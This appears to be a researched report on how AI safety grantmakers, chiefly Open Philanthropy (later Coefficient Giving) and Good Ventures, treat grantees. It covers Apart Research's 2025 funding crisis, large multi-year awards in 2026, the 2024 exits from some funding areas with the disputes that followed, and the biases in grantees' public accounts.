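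A few months later Apart was close to running out of money, with its funding due to expire in June. In an appeal on Manifund, Apart Research (2025) asked for $954,800, including about $691,000 for staff, to keep eight full-time staff and their programmes going for 12 months. Apart said that $238,700 would sustain its research and events for three months, and that with only $120,000 it would have to cut staff and all its programmes.

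Apart Research requested about 40% more than the roughly $680,000 it had raised the previous year. In an earlier version of the appeal, when the Manifund page showed $346 in donations, Apart said the previous year's funding had come from the SFF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Open Philanthropy.

In a forum post, *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, a donor who had given about $300 the previous December asked whether Apart had abruptly lost grants from major funders, why it had no cash reserve, and whether it had hired eight people too fast. One commenter guessed that Open Philanthropy had withdrawn its support and that other funders had followed. Another wondered whether Open Philanthropy was moving money away from people early in their careers.

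Apart denied the rumour, writing that "OP has not pulled any funding" and that a few smaller grants from Open Philanthropy had been pivotal. It blamed the crisis mainly on a refusal from the LTFF. Apart had been very confident of getting that grant because it had outperformed its previous one. According to Apart, its application was the second-highest rated of those its LTFF grantmaker handled, but the LTFF was short of money and turned it down because the request was too large.

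Apart gave two reasons for the short notice. Funders had answered late, which Apart called fairly normal in the field, and Open Philanthropy's team had shown "somewhat limited engagement" with its grants from the beginning. Apart didn't say which funders were late or by how long, so this is weak evidence about Open Philanthropy's speed. It also praised AI safety funders for being faster and giving more feedback than the Ford Foundation or Google's charitable arm, which it said could take a year to answer.

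Apart listed its own mistakes at some length:

- It hadn't kept track of which foundations were short of money.
- It had planned its growth on the trend in its funding from 2022 to 2024, which didn't continue in 2025. Apart thought it might have done better to stay at its mid-2024 size for longer.
- It had treated past results as a better guide to future grants than they were.
- It hadn't spent enough time in San Francisco and London, where it could have answered funders' doubts in person before they decided.
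- It had been slow to look for donors outside AI safety, who usually take about two years to win over.

It did not explain the lack of a reserve. It conceded that it could have launched the campaign earlier but called this "a minor point", which is hard to accept. Going by the published times, an organisation whose money ended on 30 June needed an investigation under way between late February and early May, and a public appeal with three weeks to run could not replace that.

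Open Philanthropy renewed its funding for Apart's hackathons with a larger grant of $161,280. Apart later estimated that a hackathon cost about $12,500, so the grant would cover about a year of monthly events. But most of Apart's staff time went to its lab and to training researchers. It wanted Open Philanthropy to help pay for the growth of that work too, and found the lack of support "somewhat hard to decipher".

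A grantee may reasonably read a renewal as approval of the whole organisation when the funder only likes one programme, which makes it harder to plan than a yes or no would. Apart said it could get money for specific research projects fairly easily, but depended on Open Philanthropy, the LTFF and the SFF for general funding. Nothing Apart published shows whether Open Philanthropy's staff told it plainly in January that they didn't expect to fund the lab. Such a warning would have let Apart begin cutting costs or looking elsewhere five months before its money ran out.

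Apart survived at about half its previous size. During the campaign its chief executive, Esben Kran, became chair of the board and stayed on as interim chief executive to find a successor. He was also building Seldon, a for-profit sister organisation, and Apart described a wider reorganisation of its programmes. Apart told potential donors that by November 2025 it had about four full-time staff and was working at capacity. It had run five hackathons since June, the latest with over 1,000 participants. It had one paper accepted at the main NeurIPS conference, a leading venue for AI research, and would have had two "but for capacity issues". It was still looking for $80,000 to $100,000 for each new hire. In 2026 it was planning an intensive in-person fellowship under a new chief executive, according to Foresight Institute's *Jaime Raldua Veuthey*.

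### Grantees with better news

Other small grantees got the money they needed, though sometimes only for a short time. ALTER (2025), an Israeli organisation, thanked Open Philanthropy and two SFF grantors for funding its AI policy work for the coming year. It could spend the grants only on that work. ALTER depended less on renewal than Apart did because its contracts, including work for the research organisation RAND and the British research agency ARIA, brought in money it could spend freely.

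ARENA, which trains engineers for AI safety research, got a grant of £845,790 (about $1 million) in January 2025, six months after its last one, according to the Longterm Wiki. Open Philanthropy changed the amount that May. The renewal seems to have been routine and to have gone well, but this is a grant record, not ARENA's own account, so it doesn't show when ARENA applied or how close it came to running out of money.

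FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, got a longer commitment. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it could now grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, offer competitive long-term jobs, and build programmes that last beyond "funding cycles". FAR.AI also stressed that having several funders would help it cope if one of them changed course.

The last claim is somewhat doubtful. According to the Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy recommended $28,675,000 of the money, over three years. If the total was only slightly over $30 million, about 95% came from one funder. FAR.AI didn't have to worry much about renewal for those three years, but it remained almost as dependent on Open Philanthropy, which would decide on the next grant.

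Kairos, which runs AI safety training programmes and supports university groups, gives the most positive account. It had three staff in January 2026. Later that year, when Coefficient Giving gave it $50 million for two years, it had 12 and hoped to have 18 by the end of the year. Kairos thanked the funder for "pushing us to be ambitious" and for substantially shaping its new strategy. It was recruiting for ten posts when it wrote this, which gave it a reason to sound positive, but its growth is real. The funder's staff encouraged Kairos to grow, whereas Apart couldn't persuade Open Philanthropy to pay for its growth.

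### The large commitments of 2026

The 2026 awards to Redwood Research and Epoch AI were even larger. Redwood studies how to use AI systems safely even if those systems are trying to cause harm, and Epoch publishes data and forecasts on AI progress. Their awards compare with those to FAR.AI and Kairos as follows.

| Grantee | Award | Length | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research (2026) | over $70 million | 2 years | over $35 million |
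| Epoch AI (2026) | $68 million | 3 years | $22.7 million |
| Kairos (2026) | $50 million | 2 years | $25 million |
| FAR.AI (2025) | $28.7 million | 3 years | $9.6 million |

Epoch first received shorter or smaller grants for four years. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists general support of $1.96 million in June 2022, $6.9 million in April 2023, $4.1 million in April 2024 and $8.5 million in April 2025, along with several smaller grants. The 2024 grant was 40% smaller than the 2023 grant. Epoch doesn't give the period each grant covered, so this may not have been a cut, but its income from the funder was clearly uneven. Redwood's general support grant in June 2023 was $5.3 million, according to the Longterm Wiki, which is less than a sixth of what Redwood now expects each year.

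A multi-year award may not arrive all at once. Epoch lists $22,732,096 from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, almost exactly a third of its $68 million award, so it is probably receiving the money in annual instalments. Neither organisation has said publicly whether the second and third payments depend on progress. Grantees can usually trust conditional approvals, but there is more time for something to go wrong before an instalment due in 2028.

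### Do small organisations get long commitments?

Some small organisations get longer grants. Kairos's case shows that having few staff is no obstacle if the funder wants the organisation to grow quickly. Applicants to the governance call could ask for $200,000 a year for two years, so a modest budget didn't rule out a longer grant either.

Public examples of longer grants are harder to find for organisations that the funder likes but doesn't want to expand. Apart and ALTER both seem to fit that description, and neither reported a grant longer than about a year. These are only a handful of cases, and small organisations may not bother to announce a two-year grant. But the pattern fits Coefficient Giving's statements that it wants its "strongest grantees to have room to run" and doesn't think every organisation should scale.

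A group can also get into the larger pool of money by merging. The research group Timaeus started in August 2023 with $143,000 from four donors working through Manifund. It later became part of Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* presents this as a success for small early grants, in a post raising money for more of them. Merging doesn't help a group that wants to remain small and independent.

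Longer grants for small organisations might even save staff time, which the funder is short of. Three one-year grants need three investigations, which usually take three to nine months in total, while one multi-year commitment takes four to six. The saving would be smaller if most renewals are quick, and the funder would lose two chances to stop paying for something that wasn't working. That seems a fair trade for a $200,000 project. As a compromise, the funder could commit two years of money and review the project after one, so that a grantee refused renewal would always have a year's warning.

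No other funder could easily replace the money that organisations with long commitments receive. Kairos will need about $25 million a year from 2028 if it keeps spending at the planned rate. That is about two fifths of all the money Longview, the next largest AI safety funder, moved in 2025. Epoch's SFF grant in October 2026 was $451,000, about 2% of what it got from Coefficient Giving that month.

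Coefficient Giving expects more donors to enter the field, and wants organisations to be large enough to use their money well. If those donors arrive, a grantee that loses a renewal in 2028 or 2029 will have more funders to apply to. But much of the new money depends on the value of AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that two existing donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn (the main donor behind the SFF), are also heavily exposed to AI. Chen asked people with relevant knowledge how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One said the AI model Claude had estimated 10%, but that their own guess would be higher. Another thought AI safety funding might matter less in that case, though a grantee would still have staff to pay.

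## What did grantees experience when Good Ventures left some areas in 2024?

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several areas, but it didn't publish a list. Only a handful of AI groups have publicly described how this affected them. The best known is Lightcone Infrastructure, whose head, Oliver Habryka, argued that the funding limits were much wider than the announcement suggested and depended more on reputation and politics than on merit. Dustin Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy's staff confirmed part of this and disputed the rest.

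### The announcement

Good Ventures said the areas it was leaving made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one programme. It had already told the grantees who were immediately affected, and it apologised to them. It wrote that the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work". It didn't expect to take on new causes in the near future. It said it had expanded quickly and was now stretched too thin, because its leaders had to spend time and energy on every new area. They wanted fewer strategies, on which they felt "more bought in".

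That phrase is hard to reconcile with the reassurance about the value of the work. One reader suspected that "limited time" was a euphemism and that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna weren't convinced by the areas they were leaving. Moskovitz replied that he thought all the areas were valuable, at least in expectation, but had drawbacks besides the expense.

If Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year, as Habryka estimated, the cuts came to less than $30 million a year. That is a small share of its giving, but a grantee could still lose most of its budget. The Shrimp Welfare Project, one of the animal charities affected, got 80–90% of its money from Open Philanthropy.

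Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, shared the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum on 14 June. He apologised to the affected grantees for the "negative surprise" and for Open Philanthropy's part in not anticipating it better. He expected his staff to face a higher bar for grants that would take up Good Ventures' limited attention. He also called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially for work on global catastrophes.

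Berger's one example of work that Good Ventures would not fund was research on whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally, often called "digital minds". Readers asked for the full list. One offered a partial list from their own knowledge: wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, digital minds and gene editing. Another asked how donors could fill gaps that nobody had named. Five months later there was still no public list, according to Tremlett's (2024) forum question *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, which asked affected groups to come forward.

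Some grantees had a fairly gentle exit. The Shrimp Welfare Project's grant ran until the end of 2025, about 18 months after the announcement, and another funder, the Navigation Fund, planned to cover the gap through 2026. One reader worried that other exits might be too quick. The reader compared them to mass layoffs in the United States, where employers have to give more notice because many people will be looking for similar jobs at once. Charities that lose the same funder also have to look for new funding at the same time. A group whose grant was about to end in June 2024 would have had far less time to do this than the Shrimp Welfare Project.

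### What AI groups reported

Lightcone runs LessWrong and a conference venue, and organised Lightspeed Grants, the funding round with the firm decision date. Habryka wrote in June 2024 that he had made his last request to Open Philanthropy about 14 months earlier. He said that after six months of delays, Open Philanthropy told him "out of the blue" that it wasn't interested in funding anything except LessWrong. He was still expecting to explain his plans, and nobody had asked him how much money he needed.

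This refusal came at least eight months before Good Ventures announced its exits, so the announcement can't have caused it, though the same preferences may have been behind both. The exits went further, and after an email about them, Habryka understood that Open Philanthropy could no longer recommend any grants to Lightcone, even for its work on AI safety.

Open Philanthropy's refusal in 2023 to give Habryka money to develop and run Lightspeed has a plausible explanation. A commenter pointed out that the programme already had a wealthy donor, Jaan Tallinn, who could pay for it, and Habryka agreed that leaving the costs to Tallinn wasn't a crazy decision. But Habryka had hoped to attract other donors through Lightspeed, and he largely stopped working on it because Open Philanthropy wouldn't help. Casual conversations with its staff had also discouraged him over the years. Moskovitz told him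 he was sorry to hear this, because he too wanted the field to have more funders, and he accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the lost time.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, told Tremlett that Good Ventures had supported much of its work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals over the previous 18 months and was now leaving both fields. Kieran Greig of Rethink Priorities thought the organisation had also lost significant funding for research on digital sentience because of the change, but called this estimate "speculative". Berger had described digital minds as a possible new area, so at least some of this loss may have been money Rethink Priorities had hoped to receive. By November 2024, Rethink Priorities had raised some replacement funds, but no long-term commitments.

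Austin Chen told Tremlett that Open Philanthropy had never funded Manifund or two related projects, the prediction market Manifold and its conference Manifest, so Manifund had no grant to lose. Chen thought the projects had at first been too hard for the funder to understand, and later too much of a reputational risk because of the speakers at Manifest. The second explanation is a guess. About a month later, Open Philanthropy's staff made Gavin Leech an offer that showed they were still reading Chen's recommendations.

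Another organisation, Leaf, ran short of money partly because Open Philanthropy had stopped making community-building grants for projects aimed at high-school students or minors. Leaf's head, Jamie Harris, described this as a policy. Most applicants got less explanation than that. Knowing the rule lets an organisation look for other funders without wondering what was wrong with its proposal.

### Habryka's larger claim

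Later in 2024 Habryka argued much more broadly on LessWrong that Open Philanthropy now wanted to fund almost none of the organisations he had been excited about. He wrote that its long-term future grantees had to avoid being a "PR risk", which meant they couldn't say strange or controversial things, oppose the funder politically or associate with people Moskovitz disliked. He thought Open Philanthropy would never tell grantees this, because saying it would cause a scandal, and would instead give them less and less money until they took the hint.

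Habryka labelled the whole comment speculation, though he was "quite confident of the broad trends". His evidence varied a lot from claim to claim. The second-hand report that FAR.AI was unhappy about pressure from Open Philanthropy also comes from this comment.

He knew about Lightcone's case first-hand. He had the refusal, the delays and the email about the exits.

Habryka objected to the phrase "withdrawing from areas" because it implied that a group could lose its grant for one project and keep its grant for another. He wrote that several Open Philanthropy staff members had told him the policy was closer to a blacklist. By his account, a group that did any work in the wrong area usually couldn't get money for anything, with occasional exceptions if that work was a very small part of what it did. He believed staff would confirm this to anyone who asked. The account is second-hand, but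 it is specific and came from people who would know. His examples were Lightcone, two summer programmes for talented students (SPARC and ESPR) and community-building groups in the Czech Republic, and he admitted that he didn't have a long list.

Several of Habryka's guesses about who else could get funding look poor now. He thought Redwood Research probably couldn't get money from Open Philanthropy, though he was "quite uncertain", and it has since won one of the funder's largest awards. He also doubted that FAR.AI could get more money for projects such as its office space, but Open Philanthropy recommended its three-year grant the following year. He may have been right about 2024, since the funder's limits may have loosened afterwards, but the grants show that these AI safety groups were not permanently shut out.

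A reader challenged another of Habryka's examples, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, because Open Philanthropy had given it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Habryka replied that he was describing what the funder had since become.

Habryka and Luke Muehlhauser also disagreed about how much had changed. Habryka said that until late 2023 staff had told him it would be extraordinary for Open Philanthropy to turn down a grant that most of them considered much better than average. Muehlhauser replied that staff had always disagreed about which grants were good enough, and that Open Philanthropy had never decided by majority vote. Muehlhauser's reply doesn't quite answer Habryka's question, which was whether something other than staff judgement now ruled out grants.

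Berger had partly answered that question in June, when he wrote that he and his staff would be somewhat more constrained and that Good Ventures had not deferred to them in weighing the costs and benefits of the exits. Habryka said that staff could no longer make a "non-trivial chunk" of their most valuable grants. Someone on the funder's side replied that "non-trivial" was right but that "huge", which Habryka had also used, was a matter of judgement.

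### Moskovitz on "reputation"

Moskovitz discussed the exits at length under Berger's post. He has since deleted his account, so the forum lists these comments as anonymous.

At first he agreed with a comment by Habryka that mentioned both public reputation and "weird" work that might be a burden in other ways. He later took this back because he thought readers had misunderstood it. He complained that people were reducing everything to public relations, when he had also mentioned energy, attention, stress and political influence, which he called "more finite than capital".

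Some of his examples had little to do with reputation. He had thought about insect welfare for a long time and still wasn't convinced that helping insects was better than helping chickens, cows or pigs, so he preferred to leave that work to someone who felt strongly about it. He had put off dealing with areas like this while Good Ventures was expanding, until there were too many of them.

He also felt responsible for what his money did. He no longer wanted to find that he had paid to give a platform to "somebody I personally loathe". A donor can reasonably refuse to pay for something he finds objectionable, even if nobody else would notice.

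Other examples were clearly about reputation. Moskovitz worried that research on digital minds would make people think AI safety was about conscious robots, as in the *Terminator* films. People in San Francisco blamed him for supporting a controversial district attorney he hadn't voted for, because Good Ventures had made a grant in 2019 to a group that later supported the attorney. After that experience, he rejected the suggestion that an independent regranting organisation would protect him, because he expected the public to hold him responsible for whatever it funded.

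Moskovitz confirmed much of what Habryka had said about the limits. He said Good Ventures had tried narrow exclusions, but he couldn't predict from a first look which grants would cause trouble, so "broad strokes were pragmatically needed". He also didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough. He no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationalist community, the circle around LessWrong, "even if it seems to have positive EV", meaning even if funding it seemed to do more good than harm on average.

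So a project could be worth funding on its expected results and still be ineligible because of the people or ideas associated with it. This is the most important part of Habryka's claim, and Moskovitz, the donor, confirmed it. They disagreed about the motive: Habryka attributed the policy to a fear of bad publicity that distorted judgements about AI safety, while Moskovitz attributed it to a limit on how much he could take responsibility for. The motive matters a lot in judging whether the policy was fair, but it makes very little difference to a rejected applicant.

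Moskovitz also said openly that he would not explain specific decisions. He said critics used any additional information to attack him, so he would "choose to be less legible instead". Some readers sympathised, and one pointed out that few movements have a main funder who spends hours answering complaints. But without explanations, grantees had to work out the rules from other people's rejections.

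### Right-of-centre policy work

Habryka's most disputed claim was that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund "anything that is even slightly right of center in any policy work". He thought this was because Moskovitz was very active in the Democratic Party. He expected AI policy groups to avoid working with conservatives for fear of losing their funding, which would make AI a more partisan issue.

When Chen reposted this in answer to Tremlett, Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied "This is false" and gave no evidence. Habryka objected that he had explained his own reasons in detail and that a flat contradiction from a senior figure left nothing to discuss. He suggested that a more accurate reply would have admitted that the funder had become more hesitant but denied that it had an absolute rule. More than a year later, another commenter complained that several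 readers had marked Robinson's comment as helpful even though it offered only an authority's reassurance. Chen, one of those readers, explained that he had partly meant to thank Robinson for replying at all.

The evidence others offered was thin. One person pointed to Open Philanthropy's support for Civita, a Norwegian think tank that works with conservative lawmakers on foreign aid, but Habryka had been talking about American politics. He gave an AI model a list of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants and asked it to find right-of-centre US policy groups, and it found none. Jeff Kaufman then asked about left-of-centre groups, and the model picked 11 of 151 grants, about 4% of the money. Most of the 11 were for housing, global health or animal welfare, and none was for AI. Kaufman doubted that several of them were left-wing at all. At most, this exercise showed that few grants on the list were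 obviously partisan.

Muehlhauser gave a much better answer in the post he published as lukeprog after the US election. He wrote that almost all the American work Open Philanthropy funded was nonpartisan or bipartisan. He said most people in AI policy were personally left of centre, so work that reached conservatives was "especially urgent and neglected". Good Ventures itself paid for much of the bipartisan work, including Horizon, a fellowship that places people in Democratic and Republican congressional offices.

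Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had declined some of this work only after a commenter noticed that his paragraph about conservatives didn't mention it. He said the boundaries were fuzzy, might move, and were far from Habryka's "even slightly". Habryka thought most readers of the original post would have concluded that Good Ventures had no such preference. Someone asked which kinds of work it had declined, but Muehlhauser doesn't seem to have answered.

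So Robinson was probably right that Habryka's sentence was false as written. But there was a real limit, which Open Philanthropy's staff had known about for some time, and a founder who read only Robinson's three words would not have learned about it.

Another commenter asked about the reason for the limit. The commenter saw no problem with Good Ventures refusing to fund certain right-wing ideas if it thought they were bad, but said it would be "a lot dodgier" to refuse work it thought was good for fear that influential Democrats might disapprove. The funder's replies don't make clear which reason applied. Moskovitz did say that his political work made him anxious about retribution, but he gave this as an example of something he was willing to put up with.

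One AI safety researcher defended even the second kind of refusal. The researcher thought it might be worth giving up some grants for political influence, because the presidential election was extremely important for AI safety and independent safety research mattered less now that AI companies did most of it. Habryka replied that dropping work associated with one party without saying so was worse than an ordinary budget cut, because it misled the rest of the field and made people trust each other less. A second critic answered that the funder should be building up research outside the companies. The researcher also assumed that avoiding conservative grants would gain influence, but nobody in the discussion showed that it did.

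### Could other donors fill the gap?

Muehlhauser wrote that in the past year his colleagues had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors to groups working on catastrophic risks, "including some organizations that GV recently exited". That is about the total value of Good Ventures' exits across all causes, though only some of the money went to groups that had lost funding. He encouraged people who didn't suit Good Ventures to apply through the open calls anyway, because his team would pass strong proposals on to other funders.

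He also said that these donors made their own decisions and rejected most of the recommendations they received. For applicants who moved from Good Ventures to these donors, payment after approval was therefore no longer nearly certain. Any one donor was likely to refuse, though several might see the proposal.

People also disagreed about how hard Open Philanthropy was trying to find these donors. An anonymous commenter was fairly confident that staff had been told to stop working on the dropped areas rather than look for new money for them. Berger replied that Open Philanthropy was open to supporting the areas if a new funder appeared and planned to do much more to find one. The commenter said this didn't match what former grantees had reported, but neither of them gave details.

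### The podcast and Open Philanthropy's reply

Habryka repeated his case in April 2025 on a podcast episode with Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton, *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*. He said the change happened between mid-2023 and early 2024. He added that even a good project had to have *obviously* low reputational risk, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

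Habryka's theory fits what happened to Lightcone in 2023 and Good Ventures' complaint that its leaders were short of time. If it is right, an applicant's investigator might fully agree with a proposal and never get the chance to defend it. But Habryka wasn't present for conversations between the two organisations, so it remains a theory.

The hosts called the episode "pretty one sided" and said Habryka was unhappy about this too. Open Philanthropy had declined their invitation to record its own episode but sent a written response, which they linked to and read out at the end. The hosts couldn't question a written statement, and their offer to record another episode with anyone who wanted to argue against Habryka remained open.

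Readers on LessWrong discussed Moskovitz's motives again under *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*. One thought that "Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation" left out too much and made him look worse than he deserved. The reader tentatively suggested that Moskovitz felt morally responsible for his grants, found it draining to answer for projects he had no time to examine, and hoped new donors would share that burden as well as the cost. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had objected to particular misreadings while confirming "the broad strokes". Judging by the comments themselves, both descriptions are fair. Another reader called the interview a "self-indulgent whinge" that helped explain why the funder might not want to support Lightcone.

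### What could an applicant have known?

The one public hint before June 2024 came from Berger, who wrote that Tuna and Moskovitz were becoming more involved and that some decisions his staff would until recently have made alone would now reflect their views. Around March, a reader asked him for concrete examples but had received no answer by June. An attentive applicant could have guessed that the donors' opinions would matter more, but not which subjects they disliked or that an unrelated project might make a whole organisation ineligible.

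Applicants could learn about digital minds and little else from the June announcement. Those who read the comments could also learn the "broad strokes" and, by the end of the year, see from Muehlhauser's replies that some conservative advocacy was excluded. This information was useful but scattered through long arguments on a forum that many academics and policy experts don't read.

On 1 October 2025, Berger posted an update saying that Good Ventures was now open to recommendations on digital minds and "a wider range" of right-of-centre AI policy work. It would also consider a couple of smaller areas, such as macrostrategy, which is big-picture research on humanity's long-term prospects. Good Ventures would decide case by case for now, and Berger hoped to develop and share clearer limits later. He didn't consider this a huge change, because Open Philanthropy was already finding other donors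 for such work.

Things have improved for applicants since then, mostly because the limits are looser. Applicants to the AI governance call, for instance, didn't have to work out beforehand which of the funder's donors would suit them. But Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have published the clearer limits Berger hoped for, or a list of the areas that Good Ventures left in 2024. It also hasn't said publicly whether an organisation can still lose the rest of its funding over one unwelcome project. An AI group that wants to start something unusual alongside its main work would be wise to ask its investigator first.

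## How representative are the public accounts?

The public accounts are biased in two opposite directions. Refused applicants and organisations in trouble have good reason to write, while satisfied grantees rarely describe how an ordinary grant went, so delays and refusals are overrepresented. But grantees who depend on the funder may keep their complaints to themselves. Nobody has measured either bias, so it isn't clear whether the accounts as a whole are too negative or too positive.

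### Who writes, and who doesn't

The most detailed complaints came from organisations in crisis. Green-Lowe published his refusal email when the Center for AI Policy was closing, and Apart explained its finances when it had only weeks of money left. The most favourable accounts, from Kairos and FAR.AI, came with news of large grants. An organisation that applied, waited three months, got its money and carried on working had no such reason to write, though this may well be the most common experience among grantees.

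The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts 226 public AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025, but only a handful of recipients seem to have written about getting one. A single call can attract 500 proposals, yet fewer than ten AI applicants seem to have written publicly about being rejected.

Almost none of the public accounts come from academics. After FTX collapsed, the new grantmaker for technical AI safety dealt largely with academics who led research groups, but none of them seems to have published an account of the experience. Professors can usually apply to government agencies as well, and many don't read the forums where people discuss these grants. This gap matters because foreign universities have the longest median wait for payment, 76 days.

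Individuals who apply for career funding say almost as little in public. Newcomers who are turned down may not want future employers in such a small field to know.

Applicants rejected at the first form say the least in public, and they are probably the largest group. Most of them spent about an hour on the form and heard back within a week, so they lost much less than Green-Lowe did, but they also learned the least about why they were rejected.

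Public accounts probably overstate typical waiting times, because hardly anyone posts about a decision that came on time. One forum user avoided this bias by logging all of their private attempts to contact Open Philanthropy's staff, whether or not they got a reply. By April 2024, 22 of the 42 attempts had received at least one reply. The log covers only one person's emails, and many of them may have had nothing to do with funding. Applicants would learn a lot from a few similar logs of applications.

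### One practice, two opinions

One complaint illustrates both biases. A forum commenter reported that Open Philanthropy had promised a grant to an AI safety project, then cut it by exactly the amount the SFF had since offered, so the project gained nothing from the SFF's grant.

The commenter soon corrected the story. An anonymous person involved explained that the SFF's $200,000 had arrived while Open Philanthropy was still deciding, and that Open Philanthropy then offered enough for the project's smaller budget, minus the $200,000. It had broken no promise. The person still disliked the result, because the SFF's grant had freed $200,000 for Open Philanthropy to spend elsewhere without increasing the project's funding. But they also regretted not telling Open Philanthropy clearly that the project could have spent the SFF's money on other things.

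Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied that Open Philanthropy had done the same thing with his grant, and called it "extremely reasonable". Nanda wanted a salary for a fixed period and had no use for more. He probably wouldn't have mentioned this if someone else hadn't complained.

An Open Philanthropy employee replied that staff couldn't tell which project the commenter meant, and asked for details in private or through an anonymous form. The commenter had left out the names partly to protect the project's chances of future funding, but without them the people best placed to confirm or correct the story couldn't do so.

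### The fear of speaking

In *Why People Use Burner Accounts*, a forum post from early 2023, an anonymous employee of an organisation with significant funding from Open Philanthropy explained why people hide their names. The employee believed that some groups in effective altruism kept blacklists and liked to think that Open Philanthropy didn't. But the employee thought even a 1–20% chance that it did was enough reason not to ask it about particular grants, because the employee's organisation might lose its funding.

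This is good evidence that people are afraid, but very weak evidence that a blacklist exists. Someone whose salary depends on one funder gains little by asking an awkward question and could lose a lot, so keeping quiet may be sensible even if the funder is tolerant.

The employee's specific allegations were poorly supported. One was that Open Philanthropy had bailed out the organisers of Future Forum, a 2022 conference, after they ran into debt. The lead organiser replied with the dates of three grant approvals, the last on 18 July, more than two weeks before the conference opened. The head of the company that helped run it confirmed that the organisers had never been in debt, and the employee retracted the claim. The employee also thought it suspicious that the Atlas Fellowship, which shared offices with Open Philanthropy, received $1.8 million in December 2022, during the pause on most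 new longtermist grants. But Open Philanthropy had announced exceptions to the pause, and an outsider couldn't know whether this grant qualified for one.

Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it in a major way, including about whether AI posed a catastrophic risk at all. Habryka replied in late 2024 that his "honest best guess" was that public criticism of Good Ventures or Moskovitz could very much affect whether a grant went through. He thought criticism of Open Philanthropy itself would matter much less.

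Both of them could be right, because disagreeing with a funder about AI is different from criticising its main donor. Muehlhauser later posted a colleague's list of examples of staff and grantees criticising leading AI companies. Two of those listed were journalists at a publication that Open Philanthropy had never funded, and he corrected this when Habryka asked. The remaining examples show that grantees can criticise AI companies, which some people had doubted, but they aren't relevant to Habryka's point about Good Ventures.

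Lightcone's case doesn't settle the question either. Open Philanthropy declined to fund most of Lightcone's work in 2023, before Habryka's long public criticisms of 2024, so those can't have been the reason. But in June 2024 Moskovitz accepted, relying on Habryka's description, that his decisions had had a "chilling effect" on people at Open Philanthropy, and said he hadn't intended this and would try to reduce it. If staff felt unable to argue with the donor, they were unlikely to encourage their grantees to argue with him.

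An internal message that gave a grantee's criticism as a reason for refusing money would be better evidence for Habryka's view, as would testimony from an investigator who had seen this happen. It would also help to know if several outspoken grantees had lost renewals while similar but quieter ones kept theirs. One refusal would prove little, since the funder turns down most proposals. The best evidence against his view would be a few grantees who had harshly criticised Good Ventures by name and then won renewals on ordinary terms. Nobody seems to have compiled a list of either kind of case. Apart's complaint about "limited engagement" would be a poor test, because it was mild and Apart praised AI safety funders in the same discussion.

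### How the funder hears complaints

In its 2018 essay on its power over grantees, Open Philanthropy wrote that other funders could be a good source of criticism. It wrote its own questions for its anonymous surveys of grantees instead of using the standard survey that many foundations commission. Under either name, it does not seem to have published any results or the number of replies. The essay describes a survey of grantees, so rejected applicants probably never received it.

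There are now two ways to complain, according to Coefficient Giving's *Contact Us*. People can fill in a feedback form, with or without giving their names. Concerns about ethical or professional misconduct go to EthicsPoint, an independent organisation that reviews each report before passing it on, and only staff who weren't involved may see it. Coefficient Giving promises to review all feedback but doesn't promise to reply.

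These channels could help a grantee who is afraid to complain openly, although the head of a three-person organisation may find it hard to describe a problem without revealing who they are. Outsiders can't see how many complaints arrive or whether they lead to changes.

In early 2023, somebody noticed that the Effective Altruism Forum had few specific criticisms of Open Philanthropy and started a *Criticism Thread* to collect them. It drew few replies, perhaps because people were afraid, weren't interested or had few complaints. The person who started it argued that alignment researchers almost needed to live in the San Francisco Bay Area and have close ties to Open Philanthropy's staff to get substantial money. But the organisations given as evidence were all in the Bay Area, and a commenter pointed out that readers could easily mistake them for the full list of major grantees. Testing the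 argument would require knowing who applied from elsewhere and failed.

### What GiveWell learned by asking

GiveWell, Open Philanthropy's former partner, has published the kind of survey that is missing for Open Philanthropy's AI grants. GiveWell funds global health work, so its results can't substitute for evidence from AI applicants, but they show what a funder can learn from one.

In 2025, GiveWell invited 122 people from 75 organisations to rate its investigations anonymously, and 80 (66%) replied. On average, they rated the process 4.6 out of 5, up from 4.2 the year before, and their satisfaction with the length of investigations 4.1, up from 3.8.

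GiveWell also reported that only five of the 22 people whose investigations hadn't led to a grant replied (23%), compared with 75% of everyone else. If the other 17 had all given GiveWell 3 out of 5, the average would have fallen to about 4.3, so the overall score is fairly reliable despite the missing replies. But five replies are too few to show how refused applicants feel, because one person giving a 1 instead of a 5 would lower that group's average by 0.8.

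The first survey, in 2024, was smaller. GiveWell invited 55 people and 32 replied, including two of the four whose late-stage investigations had ended without a grant. The rise from 4.2 to 4.6 between two groups of this size could be partly chance, and the larger number of new grants in 2025 changed who answered.

The written comments in the first survey may be more useful than the scores. Thirteen people commented on what GiveWell had led them to expect about timing, and only three were positive. GiveWell concluded that people minded the length of an investigation less than the poor communication about it, which supports Hepburn's argument that predictability matters more than speed. GiveWell responded by asking for organisations' deadlines early and offering temporary funding where appropriate. Applicants to Coefficient Giving might say much the same, but its published survey results, if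 there were any, would be much better evidence of this than Hepburn's experience with other funders.

### When good scores and bad stories are both true

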